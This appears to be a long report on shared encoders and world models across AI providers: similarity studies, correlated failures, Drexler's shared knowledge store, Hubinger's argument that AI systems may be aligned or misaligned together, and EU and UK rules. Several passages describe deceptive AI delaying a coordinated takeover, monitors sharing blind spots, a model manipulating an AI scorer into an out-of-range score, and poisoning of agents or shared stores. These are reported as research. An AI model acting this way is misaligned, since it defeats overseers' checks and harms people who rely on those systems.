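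The researchers then fitted a linear map *W*, a 384 by 384 matrix, to turn one encoder's vector for a scene into the other's, so that *z*₂ ≈ *Wz*₁. On image pairs not used for fitting, the map explained 89% of the variation in the second encoder's vectors for the toys and 85% for the front and rear cameras. Those cameras point in opposite directions, so both encoders had presumably recorded things like the weather, the time of day and the type of street.

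A linear map is plausible because this kind of training doesn't fix the coordinates. Suppose an encoder *f* and a predictor *p* make no errors. For any invertible matrix *A*, the encoder *Af* also makes no errors if its predictor undoes *A*, applies *p*, and then reapplies *A*. Two training runs can therefore learn the same information in different coordinates, though this isn't guaranteed.

Other results in the paper make the finding less impressive. When the researchers scrambled all the pixels in the toy pictures, the map still explained 62% of the variation, so a high figure doesn't prove that two encoders have captured the same structure. Agreement about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 73% to 14%, which makes it a more revealing measure. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the paper gives two different figures, 87% and 49%. A classifier trained on one encoder's vectors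 scored 51.7% on the other's after translation, only slightly more than the 49.6% it scored without translation. The encoders also learned nothing about actions, so the experiment covers only the part of a world model that represents what is there.

### Joining half of one predictor to half of another

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did include actions in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, a study of DINO-WM, the world model that adds a predictor to a frozen encoder. They trained predictors of one design for five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and handling a rope. They paired the predictors with different encoders, namely DINOv2 in four sizes, SigLIP, MAE (which learns by filling in missing pixels) and ResNet, an older type of network.

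They compared the predictors' internal vectors by nearest neighbours at several points in training. The predictors built on SigLIP and MAE generally became more like the one built on the smallest DINOv2, while the ResNet one stayed dissimilar. The predictors didn't simply inherit this similarity from their encoders. After one pass through the training data, the predictors' vectors were usually less similar to each other than the encoders' vectors were, though the similarity often recovered by the tenth pass. With longer training it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, so the predictors did not converge steadily.

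Li and colleagues tested whether similar vectors were also interchangeable by joining the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters to connect them. The table shows how often planning succeeded in two of the tasks.

| Encoder behind the first half | Encoder behind the second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 (original) | 100% | 90% |
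| SigLIP | SigLIP (original) | 100% | 86% |
| MAE | MAE (original) | 88% | 56% |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

In the maze, every combination worked fairly well. In the wall task, where the robot has to get past a barrier, joining DINOv2 and SigLIP lowered the success rate by more than 20 points, and combinations that began with MAE almost never succeeded. Li and colleagues suggest that MAE's first half lacked information the planner needed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same first half succeeded 56% of the time when paired with its own second half. At least part of the problem must be that MAE's predictor arranged the information in a way the small adapters couldn't convert.

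These world models had a lot in common, but they weren't interchangeable on the harder task. They had also learned from the same simulated environments with the same predictor design, and rival providers might not share either. Success rates don't show whether two planners fail on the same attempts.

### Translating vectors without paired examples

The most striking evidence of similarity comes from text encoders. The adapters that companies use to migrate between encoders learn from items embedded with both. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate between encoders' vectors without such pairs. It starts with a million vectors from each encoder, and the two sets come from different texts. The task is like aligning two maps of a country that have no place names and point in different directions.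 The pattern of towns is enough to align them if it is roughly the same on both maps.

vec2vec trains a translator under several constraints. A second network tries to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started. The similarities between texts should also survive translation. When the researchers removed either of these last two constraints for one pair of encoders, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

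The researchers measured accuracy by translating a text's vector and checking whether the closest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same text. Between encoders built on different language models, the match was correct for 82% to 100% of texts. But the translators had trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, and on hospital records only 1% to 60% of matches were correct. For translation to or from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, the range was 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several runs.

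This could make it easier for customers to leave a provider. A company that has lost its original documents can't re-embed them or make pairs to train an adapter, but vec2vec needs only the stored vectors. It does need many of them. In one test, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from the source encoder and 1% with 10,000. The test involved finding a text's own vector, which is easier than ranking answers to a question, so search may work less well than these figures suggest.

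Someone who steals a database of vectors can use the same method to translate them into a public encoder's space, then reconstruct the text with existing tools, without knowing which encoder produced the vectors. Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 emails from the energy company Enron. Using GPT-4o to judge the results, they found that for some pairs of encoders the reconstructions revealed information from as many as 80% of the emails. The text was garbled but included names, dates and financial details. Keeping an encoder secret is therefore poor protection, and a company should guard its stored vectors about as carefully as the documents they were made from.

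Three of the encoders compared, E5, GTE and Stella, come from different developers but are all built on BERT, a language model from Google. Vectors from different encoders can rarely be compared directly, but these three encoders' vectors were so similar that at least 99% of texts could be matched without translation. A customer who kept one of the three as a backup for another would have a second supplier but much the same representation.

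### Problems with the similarity scores

How similar two models look depends partly on the measure. A popular one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the inputs instead of only the nearest neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA rises with the number of values in each vector, even when the vectors are unrelated. For two sets of 1,024 random vectors with 1,024 values each, the expected score is about 0.5 out of 1. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

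To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and recalculated the score many times. They set a threshold *τ* that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time, and converted each real score *s* into

max(0, (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)).

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models on which inputs were close to each other, but not on how close. Two encoders could therefore return mostly the same pictures in a search, while a program that relies on exact distances could behave differently with each.

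Similarity can also come from the networks' shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. The paper argues that language models converge in how they represent their inputs but differ in how they reason about them.

The choice of test data also matters because a representation depends on the inputs as well as the model, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. Suppose every wet road in a test set is also dark. An encoder that records wetness and one that records only darkness would group the pictures the same way, and only a picture of a wet road in bright sunshine would show the difference. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection, that researchers making such comparisons may mistake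 a spurious correlation for a genuine representation.

### Similar geometry and shared errors

Even a perfect measure of similarity wouldn't show whether two encoders make the same mistakes. Suppose one provider's vectors contain 100 numbers that vary independently and by equal amounts, one of which records whether the road is wet. A rival's vectors contain the other 99 numbers but nothing about wetness. A linear map from the rival's vectors would explain 99% of the variation in the first provider's, yet only the systems using the rival's vectors would be unable to tell wet roads from dry ones.

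Two representations can also look different and hold much the same information. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small models on facts about 5,075 cities without giving them the coordinates. Separate models learned each of seven tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or giving angles. The distance models arranged the cities in thread-like shapes, and the angle models arranged them in more sheet-like ones. But for most tasks, a linear probe could still recover the cities' locations.

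Park then trained models on two or three tasks each, and the geometry of their representations became much more similar, with a CKA of about 0.85, even between models that had no task in common. This supports Huh and colleagues' argument that learning many tasks narrows the range of possible representations, at least for networks that have the same design and learn about the same small world.

Two models may also agree because both are right. Encoders that separate wet roads from dry ones will be more alike as a result, and safer to use. Models that all give the same wrong answer agree just as much as models that are all correct, but they fail together. A buyer needs cases with known answers to tell whether models agree because they are right or because they share errors. Kim and colleagues used such cases to compare language models and found that rival companies' models often gave the same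 wrong answers. Neither of the world-model studies compared errors case by case.

### Fresh data or another training run

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold work out when separately trained models will fail independently. Suppose a training method gets a particular case wrong with probability *q*. The randomness comes from which examples are in the training data and from random choices during training, such as the network's starting values. If *t* providers use the method on independent samples of data, the probability that they all get the case wrong is *q*ᵗ.

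If the providers all train on the same dataset, their representations will all share the mistakes it causes, although a mistake caused by random choices in one training run will often disappear in another.

Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for methods whose answers depend little on the particular sample. Suppose that with the same random choices but two different datasets, a method gives the same answer on a case with probability at least 1 − *ρ*. If *q* is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of datasets, the probability that *k* runs on the same dataset all fail is at most

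(2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ.

If *q* is 5% and *ρ* is 1%, then for at least nine datasets in ten, the probability that three runs all fail is at most 0.8%. With three independent datasets, it would be 0.0125%. Methods this stable also need a lot of data, so giving each model its own sample is usually more efficient.

Extra runs can't help with something that is missing from the data. Suppose one road user in 10,000 rides a hand-powered tricycle, and an encoder can represent these riders only if its training data include at least one. If a fraction *p* of people belong to a group, a random dataset of *n* people contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 10,000 road users, that is 37%, and it would take about 46,000 to reduce it to 1%. Every model trained on a dataset without these riders would fail them, though its overall accuracy could still be excellent.

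If three providers each collected their own data on 10,000 road users, there would be a 5% chance that none of them found a tricycle rider. The chance would be the same for a single shared dataset of 30,000. Sharing is better for the riders in this example, because all three encoders can learn from any rider that one provider finds. Riders are protected by more independent data in total, and providers that copy the same websites add little of it.

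A similar calculation applies to shared encoders. Suppose nine out of ten encoders a provider might have trained would record a detail, and programs built on them would get the case wrong 2% of the time. The tenth would lose the detail, and programs built on it would be wrong 82% of the time. On average, a program is wrong 10% of the time. If three companies use independently trained encoders, all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time. If they share one encoder, the figure is 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³, or 5.5%. In practice, companies that buy from rival providers probably fall somewhere in between, because their encoders are different but not independent.

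### Data, sensors, objectives and providers

Training on different data is the best-supported way to make providers' representations more independent. Theory supports it, and so do experiments by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, in which failures generally overlapped less when models didn't share training data. However, a buyer may struggle to find out whether two providers' datasets really differ, since providers often don't publish them.

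The argument for different sensors is strong but mostly theoretical. Huh and colleagues accept that models can't fully converge if they receive different information. Touch, for instance, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. A second camera is less certain to help than a wheel-slip sensor, because Social-JEPA's encoders matched closely even from opposite viewpoints. None of these studies measured how much an additional sensor reduces joint failures.

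DINOv2 can separate pictures that CLIP confuses, which suggests that a different training objective can also help. But the two encoders also differ in their training data, so the objective may not explain all of the improvement. Park's results suggest that the benefit may shrink as providers train general-purpose encoders for many tasks at once.

Changing providers is the protection against shared errors with the least evidence to support it. The BERT-based encoders were nearly interchangeable in the matching test even though they came from different developers. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment with language-model agents, changing the company also made no significant difference beyond the effect of changing the model. A second provider is still useful if the first has an outage, raises its prices or withdraws its encoder. But a company that wants protection from shared errors should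 ask what each encoder was built on and what data it learned from, then test both on the same streets and count how often they fail together.

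## What would a shared representation mean for the alignment of advanced AI?

An AI system is aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of the people it works for. A delivery robot whose encoder confuses wet roads with dry ones makes mistakes, but its goal is still to deliver the parcel. As AI systems become more capable, it matters more whether a shared representation would help people keep them all aligned or make them all misaligned together. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that shared knowledge could make AI systems easier to correct. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that systems with similar training will probably be aligned or misaligned together. Neither was writing about encoders shared between companies, and the evidence is mostly arguments, with a few experiments on language models.

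### A library that machines read and write

*Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) proposes that AI systems keep much of their knowledge in a large external store that many systems can read and extend. The entries would be "quasilinguistic neural representations", or QNRs. Each QNR is a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, and its nodes carry embeddings. The embeddings act as words and the links act as grammar. A QNR of a street might have one node for a van, one for a cyclist and one for wet asphalt, with links recording where each thing is. A typical encoder mixes all of this together in its vectors.

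An embedding can represent any word, but also things no phrase would capture, such as a particular face. A graph can reproduce the structure of any sentence, and can also have structures that sentences can't. Drexler therefore concludes that QNRs can be strictly more expressive than natural language. This doesn't establish that machines would learn to write QNRs well. He makes the case at greater length in his full report, *QNRs* (2021).

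Drexler's 2022 essay *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* develops the implications for alignment. It points out that large language models have memorised telephone numbers, email addresses and the first 824 digits of pi. Storing such facts in a huge neural network is inefficient and makes them hard to correct. Drexler would leave skills and common sense in the network and move detailed knowledge to an external store, where a system could find it by comparing embeddings. Many AI systems already look up documents this way, but in Drexler's version they would also write new entries for other machines to use.

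### One correction for many agents

If each fact or rule has its own entry, people could find and correct any that are wrong. Agents (AI systems that take actions) would then act on the corrected knowledge without having to learn it from their own experience.

Suppose the store, like the world model that trained cars to drive too fast in rain, gives the grip of tyres on wet asphalt as 0.6 when it is really 0.4. An editor could correct that one entry, and every car that consults it would slow down on wet roads, whichever company made it. With today's encoders, the provider would have to train a new version, and customers would have to re-embed their data and retest their programs.

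But a correction may not reach every system that relies on the store. Drexler notes that a network could learn the store's contents during training and then work without constantly consulting it. A car that had learned the old number this way would keep taking wet bends too fast until somebody retrained it.

Editing an embedding is also harder than editing a number. Suppose a driving program estimates grip from an entry's vector using a linear probe with weights *w*₁, and an editor wants to lower the estimate by *c*. The smallest change that does this subtracts *c* *w*₁/|*w*₁|² from the vector. If another program scores the same entry with weights *w*₂, its score falls by *c*(*w*₁·*w*₂)/|*w*₁|². When *w*₁ and *w*₂ have the same length and the cosine between them is 0.3, that is a fall of 0.3*c*, though nobody meant to change the second score. An editor who knew *w*₂ could avoid this, but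 whoever runs the store is unlikely to know every program that reads it.

Drexler expects training to favour entries with distinct meanings that people could translate at least roughly into ordinary language. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but little more. That would help them find the right part of the store, but not work out what to change.

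A commenter on the essay objected that a powerful learning system will use whatever representation works best, even if people can't understand it. If developers forced the system to keep its knowledge in tidy graphs, knowledge that didn't fit would move into the parts they left unconstrained. The store would look readable, but the system would rely mostly on the network that interprets it. Drexler replied that where knowledge ends up depends on how developers distribute computation and information among systems. He also accepted that agents will need opaque networks to act skilfully, and sees the store as a complement to them.

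The objection seems stronger for skills than for facts. A car's network gains little by memorising the grip of every road surface if it can look that up quickly and reliably. But the skill of using that information while swerving around a cyclist would probably stay in the network, where an editor can't reach it.

### Who would run the store

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Drexler's full report in 2022, thought the most obvious outcome was that Google would build such a system for its own purposes, like placing advertisements. A few competitors would copy the idea within months, and their profits would let them outspend everyone else. Each company would then have its own store, and one company's correction wouldn't reach another's agents.

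McCluskey also considered a public version, in which Wikipedia adds a machine-readable entry to each of its widely used pages. Wikipedia can attract enough volunteers to compete with Google's resources for this kind of work. He had hoped that volunteers could add concepts one at a time, as they add articles now. After looking into it, he doubted that this would work well and concluded that the project would need more central management than Wikipedia usually has.

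This is difficult because all the entries have to share an embedding space. Two editors can write good English sentences without consulting each other, but if they use different encoders, their vectors can't be compared. They could agree to use one encoder permanently, but meanings change as knowledge grows. Another commenter on Drexler's essay pointed out that neither it nor the 2021 prospectus deals with this drift. If the encoder changes, somebody has to decide when to recompute the whole store, and every system that reads it has to adapt. A public body could be more open about that decision than a company, but it would still be deciding for everyone.

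McCluskey guessed that even a successful public store would do only a little to spread power over AI. Representing the content of whole books would be harder than representing individual words and concepts, and might be restricted by copyright law. Companies would also have commercial reasons to keep their best models of the economy private. He imagined a dozen small teams building rival stores from public sources, but expected them to struggle to get enough computing power and staff.

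### If everyone copies the first system

Hubinger argues that most organisations will buy or license the first advanced AI system instead of training their own, because running many copies of a system is cheap compared with training it. Those that do train a competitor, such as a government that distrusts a foreign model, will probably copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. He also expects developers to use the first system to help build the next. More reckless developers may eventually afford an equivalent system, but by then the leading developers will be far ahead.

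If this is right, advanced systems will tend to be either all aligned or all misaligned. Hubinger concludes that developers have to align the first advanced system correctly, because they can't count on aligned systems to restrain misaligned ones or on later experience to correct the mistake.

The premise about cost has some support. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) also expect a small number of similar models to power many agents if current trends continue. But they note that newer developers have produced cheaper models that match the best, which makes it less likely that everyone will depend on a single system.

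In the discussion of Hubinger's essay, one critic accepted that systems would use similar algorithms but expected companies to fine-tune them on very different data. The critic argued that similar algorithms therefore don't guarantee similar alignment, since alignment depends on fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly specifies which task it should do, and that a system that already has some other goal will probably keep it.

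No one in the exchange had a test that could settle this. Backdoors in image encoders are a rough comparison, since further training removed some from CLIP but left another in place. A hidden goal in an advanced system might be easier or harder to remove than a planted response to a particular pattern.

Another commenter thought a second developer might save money by skimping on alignment, which would produce a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems. Hubinger expected developers to care about alignment and to see copying an earlier method as the safest choice. There are historical examples of both copying and variety. By the Second World War, rival air forces had settled on similar metal monoplanes, but the Manhattan Project built two quite different atomic bombs because its scientists weren't sure which would work.

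Experiments on neural networks have since given Hubinger's view some indirect support. Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Variance is how much predictions from separate training runs differ from their average. In several experiments, variance rose as networks grew, peaked and then fell, so very large networks trained in the same way made increasingly similar predictions. But these experiments measured predictions on ordinary test data, where a system waiting for a chance to deceive people could give the same answers as an honest one.

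### Would there be a warning?

Hubinger also expected no warning before a disaster caused by deceptive AI. He defined a warning as obvious harm caused by a deployed, misaligned system that was trying to avoid detection. A misaligned system may act prematurely to prevent a rival or replacement with different goals from succeeding first, but systems that share the same goals can wait until they are strong enough to succeed together.

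The same critic replied that this would require a sudden jump from systems that can barely deceive anyone to systems that can coordinate a takeover. If progress is gradual, the critic argued, people should catch clumsy attempts first, as they catch dishonest colleagues. A third participant disagreed and gave the example of a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The crew may grow stronger gradually, but the captain may see nothing until they are ready, because they know when they are too weak to win and wait.

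The critic eventually gave probabilities for different kinds of warning, assuming gradual progress and that nobody had solved the problem by the time systems could do that much damage:

| Kind of warning | Critic's probability |
|---|---|
| Some actual damage, mostly to reputation and trust | 95% |
| Harm comparable to things the law punishes | 90% |
| Major damage that makes headlines everywhere | 60% |
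| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

These are one person's guesses from 2020, but they show that some of the dispute was about what counts as a warning. The critic and the third participant both thought there might never be a failed attempt by AI systems to take over the world. They disagreed about whether smaller incidents were likely to come first, and about how much more careful those incidents would make people.

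A shared representation has no clear effect on this dispute. It could help deceptive systems predict each other, but it doesn't give them a common goal or a reason to trust one another.

### Shared beliefs and different goals

Two robots can use the same world model to pursue conflicting goals. If both use LeWM, but one's goal is a picture of a cup on a shelf and the other's is a picture of the cup in a bin, they will make the same forecasts and choose different actions. Hubinger's critic pointed out that even identical systems can conflict if each works for a different owner. Hammond and colleagues warn that even capable agents with very similar, well-aligned objectives can produce disastrous results together.

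A shared world model gives much less reason to expect similar alignment than the shared training Hubinger had in mind. One company could build an aligned planner on the same world model that a careless rival uses for a misaligned one.

A representation limits which goals a system can learn. Suppose a care home's robots use an encoder that produces the same vector *z* for a resident who is asleep and one who has fainted. If a robot's reward *U*(*z*) is computed only from that vector, the reward is the same in both cases, so training can't teach the robot to call for help in one and keep quiet in the other. Robots from five companies that use this encoder could all have this flaw, even if every company had sincerely tried to make its robot care about residents' health.

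A shared representation might also push systems towards similar bad goals. Hubinger expected misaligned goals to be simpler stand-ins for what people want, and much the same across training runs. If a shared encoder makes it easy to detect whether a resident is lying still but hard to detect whether they are comfortable, several companies' robots might learn to keep residents still. This is a guess that none of the experiments described here tests.

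### Checkers with the same blind spot

Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, because people can't review everything the systems do. A shared representation can undermine these checks even when the agent and its checker have different goals. If the care home's monitoring software reads the same vectors as its robots, it can't detect that a resident has fainted either.

Suppose a robot makes one dangerous decision in every 1,000 tasks, and the monitor misses 5% of these decisions for unrelated reasons. The monitor then misses a dangerous decision in one task in 20,000. If half the dangerous decisions happen because the shared vectors lack some detail, the monitor misses all of those and 5% of the rest, which raises the rate to about one task in 1,900. The monitor would still catch 95% of dangerous decisions in a test that included only those with other causes.

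The evidence on AI checkers comes from language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for the overlap expected by chance. It found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. People are likely to rely more on AI checkers as mistakes become harder to spot, and the checkers may become less independent at the same time. Question difficulty could explain part of the overlap, as it can in other comparisons of language models.

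In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a model exploited a checker from its own family. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain phrases can manipulate language models, and asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest score. When told another language model would do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and got a larger Llama 2 model to give a score of 1,000 on a scale that stopped at 10. It never tried this when told a person would score the reviews. The experiment shows that a model can learn about a checker's weakness from documents and use it unprompted. The researchers didn't report a comparison with an unrelated scorer, so the experiment doesn't show that belonging to the same family made the attack easier.

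### When an error travels as easily as a correction

For ordinary mistakes, a shared store could be much safer than many private ones. Suppose 1,000 agents rely on a false entry that would cause each of them a problem once every 1,000 days on average. The first problem would appear after about a day. If the store were shared, and its operator heard about the problem and corrected the entry immediately, the agents would have relied on the error for about 1,000 agent-days in total. If each agent had a private store with the same error and learned only from its own problems, the total would be about a million agent-days.

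A shared store also lets agents go back to the original version of a piece of information. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested whether it could still answer factual questions about them from the latest version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models would probably lose less, but agents that consulted the original would avoid the accumulated errors, provided the original was right.

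The advantage disappears if nobody can recognise the mistake, or if the people who notice it cannot report it to the operator. Companies that share a frozen encoder today are often in that position, because they share a source of error but lack the readable entries that would let somebody correct it.

Attackers could benefit more than editors, because they can choose an error that does no visible harm until many agents act on it at once. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which Gu and colleagues used one doctored image to spread malicious instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For comparison, a group that doubles at every step passes a million after 20. They also cite Ju and colleagues, who altered one agent's parameters so that it treated false information as true. The falsehood spread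 through group chats and persisted when agents saved what they had heard for later retrieval. With a shared store, an attacker wouldn't need agents to pass anything on. Changing the stored grip of wet asphalt from 0.4 back to 0.6 would affect each car the next time it looked up the number.

Drexler wants machines to write to the store as well as read it, so that knowledge accumulates. An attacker could then corrupt the store through any agent with permission to write, and a mistaken agent could do the same damage by accident. Letting only a few trusted editors make changes would reduce both risks, but it would slow down corrections and give those editors control over the information everyone else's AI systems rely on.

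## What do existing laws require, and which safeguards would address the risks?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. A shared encoder that outputs only vectors probably doesn't qualify, even if many companies build on it for many purposes. Financial regulators supervise suppliers that many banks have in common, but so far they have mostly chosen cloud, data and technology companies. Protection against a flawed or withdrawn encoder therefore has to come mostly from contracts and from safeguards that no law requires.

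### Does an encoder count as a general-purpose model?

Under the Act, a general-purpose model displays significant generality, performs a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many kinds of downstream systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

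An encoder that outputs only vectors fails the second part, no matter how much computation was used to train it. Many popular encoders also fail the first part. Training a network takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens it processes. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 22.7 million parameters, so it would have to process about 730 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

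Vector-only encoders appear to fall outside the rules under this test, but there is a reasonable case that they don't. The test is only indicative, and in exceptional cases a model that fails it can still count if it is general and capable enough. A recital of the Act also treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. The largest version of DINOv2, with about 1.1 billion parameters, fits that description. However, the Commission argues that language gives a model a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output. It also lists a model trained specifically for weather patterns or physical systems as an example outside the rules, and AlphaEarth looks similar. The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

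A world model that generates video from text is easier to classify. NVIDIA lists text and video among Cosmos 3's outputs, so the model should count if its training passed the threshold. Two models could make the same error about how cars behave on wet roads, yet fall under different rules because one generates video and the other returns numbers. Zhang and colleagues warn that developers can easily game or outgrow thresholds set for each category of model, and they favor basing safeguards on how people use a model instead.

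The rules leave another gap when a company turns a language model into an encoder. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Training a language model to produce good embeddings usually takes far less. The original developer would have to document the language model, but nobody would have to document how the conversion changed it.

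### What providers must tell the companies that build on them

The European Commission's current text of *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to give downstream developers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the intended tasks, the architecture, the number of parameters, the format of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. Providers must keep this information up to date, but the list doesn't require them to give a minimum period of notice before changing or withdrawing a model, or to say whether old and new vectors are compatible.

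Providers must also publish a summary of the training data. This could help a buyer judge whether two encoders learned from the same websites. Whether their errors are independent depends more on that than on whether different companies made them. If encoders fall outside the rules, though, buyers have no right to a summary.

A provider that releases a model's weights and other details under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare documentation for downstream developers, though it must still publish the public summary. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

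A separate duty applies when a model is used in a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. The version of Article 25 that the European Commission now publishes requires the company behind the system and the supplier of any AI model or component in it to sign a written agreement. The agreement sets out the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The duty applies whether or not the model is general-purpose, so it should cover a paid encoder that returns only vectors.

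The article's requirement for an agreement probably doesn't cover a free encoder. The article exempts "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models" that a supplier offers the public under an open-source licence. An amendment in July 2026 added AI models by name to the list of supplies that need an agreement, but not to the exemption. A lawyer could therefore argue that an open-source encoder is a model and needs an agreement. But it seems more natural to read the exemption as covering the encoder, because its wording treats general-purpose models as a kind of component, and because a laboratory could hardly sign a contract with everyone who downloads a file.

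The table shows how the two sets of duties would probably apply. Apart from the treatment of generative models, these are inferences.

| What the provider supplies | Must it document the model for downstream developers? | Must it sign an agreement with the maker of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from a paid encoder | Probably not | Yes |
| A free open-source encoder | Probably not | Probably not |
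| A closed world model that generates video from text | Yes, above 10²³ FLOP | Yes |
| An open-source world model that generates video from text | No, unless it poses systemic risk | Yes, above 10²³ FLOP |
| Published vectors, such as AlphaEarth's | Probably not | Unclear |

The agreement may also be hard to get. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes customers who reach a model through a cloud company and have no contract with its maker. For example, a firm that sells diagnostic software to a hospital might rent its model from a cloud company, which licenses it from a developer. The firm can ask the cloud company for help, but the cloud company may not know how the developer trained the model. Schnurr also warns that suppliers who can't tell how much they will have to disclose may refuse to serve high-risk customers. CERRE, the think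 tank that published the paper, reports support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which might prefer narrower duties.

A customer can also turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. The original provider must then pass on documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not use the system that way.

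The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission first used its powers to enforce them a year later. It demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The July amendment delayed most of the high-risk rules, apparently including the written agreements. The rules for uses such as hiring and education now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment also removed machinery from the products whose safety components must meet the full high-risk rules, and left the AI rules for machinery to further legislation.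 A delivery robot would probably count as machinery, so the EU has yet to write many of the rules that would apply to it.

### How regulators supervise the suppliers that banks share

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let financial regulators supervise technology companies that many banks and insurers depend on. In November 2025 they named 19 critical providers, which according to PwC Legal include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and suppliers of financial data such as Bloomberg. Regulators applied four criteria set by the law (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025). One criterion is how easily customers could replace the supplier. It suits encoders well, because even a cheap encoder service can be very hard to replace once a bank has stored millions of vectors made with it.

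OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the Dora third-party list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). A lead overseer can demand information from listed companies, inspect them, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties. These powers may be weaker outside Europe. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators would have over cloud providers, although the list includes some of their European subsidiaries.

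The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury named four cloud providers in July 2026 and five more companies, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Bank of England and two other regulators oversee only those of the companies' services that matter to the financial system. BlackRock's response mentioned Aladdin, a platform that investment firms use to manage portfolios and measure risk. If oversight extends to Aladdin's risk calculations, it would be the nearest precedent for supervising a shared model.

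In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers and increasingly similar market behaviour among the main risks from AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that month found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications at British financial firms. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of all model providers that firms named, compared with 73% for the top three cloud providers. The survey counted models of every kind, so its figures don't measure how many firms share an encoder.

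The AI Act applies directly to some models, whichever cloud hosts them, while DORA and the British regime don't yet cover any company because of its AI models. A DORA overseer could probably ask Google Cloud or Microsoft about an encoder they sell if enough banks relied on it. But both regimes mainly aim to keep services running, and an encoder can give wet and dry roads the same vector without any outage. Supervisors would need to treat a widespread error as a failure of the service, and have staff who could recognise one.

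### What competition authorities have done

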